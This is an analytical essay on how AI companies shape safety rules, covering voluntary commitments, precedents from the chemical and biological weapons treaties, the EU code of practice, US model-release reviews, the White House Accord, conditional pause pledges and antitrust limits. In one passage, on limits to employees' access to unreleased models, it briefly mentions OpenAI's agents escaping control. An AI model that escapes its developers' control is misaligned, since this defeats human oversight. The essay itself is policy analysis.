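Companies want milder rules, one rule instead of many, or rules that also bind their competitors. These aims can conflict. Suppose that, without a rule, one developer would test its models for 30 days and a rival would test for 5. A 30-day rule would delay only the rival, by 25 days. The careful developer may sincerely fear an accident, but it also has a commercial reason to support the rule. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has called the leading companies' safety campaign a strategy to shut out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent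 Advantage*, an opinion blog that agrees with him.

### Volunteering to avoid a law

Economists have studied why companies accept voluntary rules that cost them money. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli argued in 1998 that polluters often enter voluntary agreements because they face the threat of legislation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett added in 2000 that companies may do just enough to persuade critics that campaigning for a law isn't worth the effort.

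Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a law requiring 45 days of testing. Its expected loss is 22.5 days. If all the leading companies promise 10 days, the chance of a law falls to 20 per cent and the expected loss falls to (0.2 × 45) + (0.8 × 10) = 17 days, so the promise is worth making. But if the chance of a law were only 15 per cent to begin with, the company would expect to lose 6.75 days by doing nothing, so it would have no reason to offer 10.

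Each company would also prefer that the others make the promise without it. If one stays out and the chance of a law remains 20 per cent, it expects to lose only 9 days. If legislators notice its absence and the chance rises to 40 per cent, it expects to lose 18 days, slightly more than it would by joining. Voluntary terms should therefore work best in an industry with a few large companies, where legislators would notice if one stayed out, and this describes frontier AI fairly well.

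Voluntary commitments can also make a law more likely, because they show legislators that the industry can comply with it. California, for example, made safety frameworks compulsory after companies had promised them in Seoul.

Voluntary terms may also fail to change what companies do. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members were, if anything, reducing their pollution more slowly. At the time the programme had no outside audits or effective penalties, so a careless company could join for the reputation.

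### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical manufacturers accepted binding international inspections in the 1990s, even though inspectors might learn their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit civilian plants that make certain chemicals.

The chemical industry's trade associations spent years helping diplomats write the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and some companies opened plants for practice inspections. The treaty has an annex on protecting confidential information, and a host can cover equipment or switch off displays unrelated to the inspection. The industry also wanted to repair its reputation after Bhopal and Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s.

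The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. The American chemical manufacturers' association estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

Drug and biotechnology companies took the opposite position on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, so in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The main American drug manufacturers' association opposed routine visits to its members' laboratories. The chairman's compromise text of March 2001 let the host decide what routine visitors could see, but the United States rejected it that July. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the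 text would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Mostly large quantities of listed chemicals | Organisms that can grow from a tiny sample |
| What a visitor might take away | Knowledge of a process | A copy of a valuable strain |
| Cost of staying outside | Lost exports | Little |
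| Position of American industry | For inspections | Against routine visits |

Governments had their own reasons for their positions on both agreements, apart from what industry wanted. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, before there was a treaty. The Pentagon had secret biodefence projects that it didn't want foreigners to see, some of which the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. European drug companies shared many of the American companies' worries, yet EU governments supported the biological protocol. Industry support probably helped the chemical treaty through a doubtful Senate, and industry opposition to the biological protocol probably added to Washington's existing reasons for rejecting it.

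Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product, just as someone who takes a bacterial strain can grow more of it. But governments could borrow the trade incentive from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If members bought AI for their hospitals and power grids only from developers that accepted inspections, companies that refused would lose customers. This would work only if members made up enough of the market, which today would probably require the United States to join.

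### The EU's code of practice

The EU passed the AI Act before it asked companies to help write the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks but leaves most of the details to the code. A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act, so companies were negotiating over what an existing duty would mean in practice.

Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

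| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU writes to the Commission to oppose the code |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the code passes |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |

Some of the text became milder. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. The third moved it to a list of further risks to consider, leaving four mandatory ones: chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Lobbying by companies is a plausible cause, since they had argued from the start for a shorter list. The American letter can't have caused the change, because it arrived a month later.

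The final code still requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models. A developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few evaluators exist.

More than two dozen companies signed the whole code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

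The Commission promised signatories a simpler way to show that they complied with the Act, and said companies that didn't sign might face more requests for information. These incentives persuaded most companies to sign. Meta may have judged that refusing carried little risk, since the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rules on copyright and transparency, even though the safety chapter was supposed to be the most demanding for frontier companies. An international standard limited to safety might therefore attract some companies that reject broader AI laws.

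### The American release standards

In the United States, companies negotiated over an AI safety order before the president signed it. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of cyberattacks, the administration drafted an order under which companies could submit frontier models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

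Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary scheme, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). But Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned Trump in the hours before the planned signing on 21 May and warned that reviews could slow development. Trump called off the signing while some executives were already on their way to Washington.

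The callers' lobbying probably mattered most by giving officials who already opposed the order a reason to stop it. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reports that the callers also won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

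On 2 June, Trump signed a new version that cut the 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico described this as the industry's latest victory. The signed order also ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The 90-day and 30-day limits were both maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a company could have offered no days under either. The cut mattered more for later negotiations. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Bessent had been waiting for the administration to settle its domestic policy before exploring a similar framework with China. Once the order set the maximum at 30 days, an American negotiator could hardly ask Beijing for 90. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks may therefore have influenced the American position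 in talks they didn't attend.

The order set a deadline of 1 August for settling the details. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that in July officials and companies were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who would get access in the United States and abroad. The White House finished on time and briefed selected companies on 4 August. Reports disagree about what the companies knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, whereas Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not yet seen the details. Both could be right if the companies had commented on an early draft but not seen the final text.

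The White House has not published the framework, but people who attended the briefing described it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review of up to 30 days, the developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

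The limit on employees could be the strictest part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that earlier proposals often overlooked companies' own use of unreleased models, and one such model was partly behind OpenAI's escaped agents that summer. But officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the limit applied.

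The companies at the briefing accepted the arrangement, according to Nolan. Smaller and open-source developers were less happy. The framework doesn't cover their models, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But the exclusion also spares them a review, so its overall effect on them is unclear. The framework also leaves out the open Chinese models that Washington worries about, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

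The order creates no power to refuse a licence, so it does not strictly establish a licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress nevertheless both called the result a "de facto licensing regime". After the June suspension of Anthropic's models, a developer that declined a voluntary review had reason to wonder what the government would do next. Companies had earlier volunteered because they feared a law, but this time they may have feared an order that the government could issue in a day.

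Secrecy weakens the framework as a basis for international standards. GCSP called the June order a template that other governments could adapt. They can adapt the published order, but not benchmarks and thresholds they aren't allowed to see. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The White House Accord

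The accord of 29 September was public but much less specific. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The Standard reported that Microsoft did not sign, although it builds its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

The signatories of the AI accord promised four layers of control. They set the first dates when they met US administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

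| Layer | What each company promised | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
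| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports | "Aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the minimum standards in the December statement are internal. A company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually correct this.

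Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that broke its promises, a job the accord gives to nobody. He added that companies can't simply ignore a voluntary code, and American law partly supports him. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would run a real risk of FTC action. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", the word the accord uses.

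Amodei called the accord "a start". Zuckerberg was warmer, calling it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He had lobbied against a voluntary government review in May, so his enthusiasm suggests that the accord required little that Meta opposed.

AI Central makes the harshest case against the accord, arguing that every signatory already had all four layers, that the accord asks for less than any of them had publicly demanded, and that turning it into law would burden smaller rivals without such systems. It is doubtful that every signatory already had all four layers, because the companies gave themselves until the end of December to form the teams and hire the auditors. The leading developers also have more experience testing models than auditing whether a company's controls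 work. The claim about public demands is too sweeping, given Zuckerberg's record.

The argument about smaller rivals is stronger, since a start-up with ten employees can't easily set up an independent board committee. But a law could exempt companies below a threshold of computing power or revenue, as some state laws do. Companies just above the threshold would suffer most.

The companies signed the accord five weeks before an election that their critics were likely to win. The threat of legislation should make voluntary commitments attractive at such a time. It should become clearer in 2027 whether the accord helps to prevent a law, if legislators start citing it as a reason not to act.

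### Promises that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It removed this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careful company loses influence and the world may be no safer. But if every developer adopted the same rule, only one that was far ahead would pause, so in a close race none would. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and 15 other companies made in Seoul, which had no exception for a company whose rivals kept going. OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released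 a high-risk system without comparable ones.

These policies never tied the companies' hands in Fearon's sense, because the companies could rewrite them. Breaking a promise made to customers in a contract, or to a regulator under a law, would cost them more.

Amodei tried to change what competitors would do with his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed independent evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no comparable promise. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

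Each company can act alone on evaluators and see whether the other follows. Slowing down is harder because a company that slows alone may lose its lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down if others do is believable only if the others would soon notice cheating and could respond by speeding up again. Some developers may instead be in an assurance game, in which each prefers to slow down if the others do too. Mutual reassurance is then enough, but a developer can't easily prove it has these preferences, since a cheater would claim the same.

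A conditional promise can also commit a company to little if its condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose each of six leading developers has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to slow down. If the promise takes effect only when all six agree, the chance is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If it takes effect when at least four agree, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the choice of condition still matters. A company that promises to slow down if everyone does, including every Chinese laboratory, is promising much less than one whose condition names only three rivals.

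Conditional promises are more credible when they specify who has to agree, what they have to do, how others will check and when the commitment starts. Treaties already set such conditions. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, enters into force only after five ratifications. Amodei's essay came closest to this level of detail on evaluators. Neither he nor Altman had committed his company to a particular slowdown that would begin once named rivals had agreed to the same.

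On 21 September OpenAI proposed international standards for advanced AI. For a company, a standard that governments enforce has an advantage over a voluntary promise, because it also applies to competitors that have promised nothing. The proposal alone committed OpenAI to little, since only governments could adopt the standards and the US government had refused international control. OpenAI would make its support more convincing by following the proposed terms before they became compulsory, or by endorsing a US law that imposed them.

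### What competition law allows

Even companies that trust one another may not be allowed to agree on a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output, and an agreement to release fewer models or release them later closely resembles one.

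Good intentions are a weak defence in competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safer technology, AI companies would be holding back a riskier one, but a court would still ask why competitors had made that decision among themselves.

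| What companies might do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Decide alone to pause | Lawful |
| Share information about accidents and security flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Write a common testing standard open to all | Usually lawful if it doesn't unfairly exclude rivals |
| Agree on release dates or a limit on training | Risky without legal protection |
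| Lobby together for a law | Generally protected |

Government approval doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and rejected their argument that federal officials had known and approved. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they began discussing how to slow releases at their regular meetings. The danger is more than theoretical, because Ferguson suspects their motives and the FTC was already investigating several AI companies when they signed.

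The threat of an investigation can discourage even lawful cooperation. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emission limits in a deal with California. It closed the case in early 2020 without taking action. AI companies that each accepted a state's testing terms would probably have a good defence too, but they might spend months answering investigators' questions.

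To reduce their antitrust risk, companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed safety agreement, although its answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, ideally on the condition that companies make the terms public and don't discuss prices.

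A binding rule avoids most of the antitrust problem because each company is obeying the law instead of agreeing with its rivals. Companies can also ask for such a rule together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying. The leading developers could therefore lawfully urge the US and Chinese governments to impose a pause, even though they might break the law if they agreed to one among themselves.
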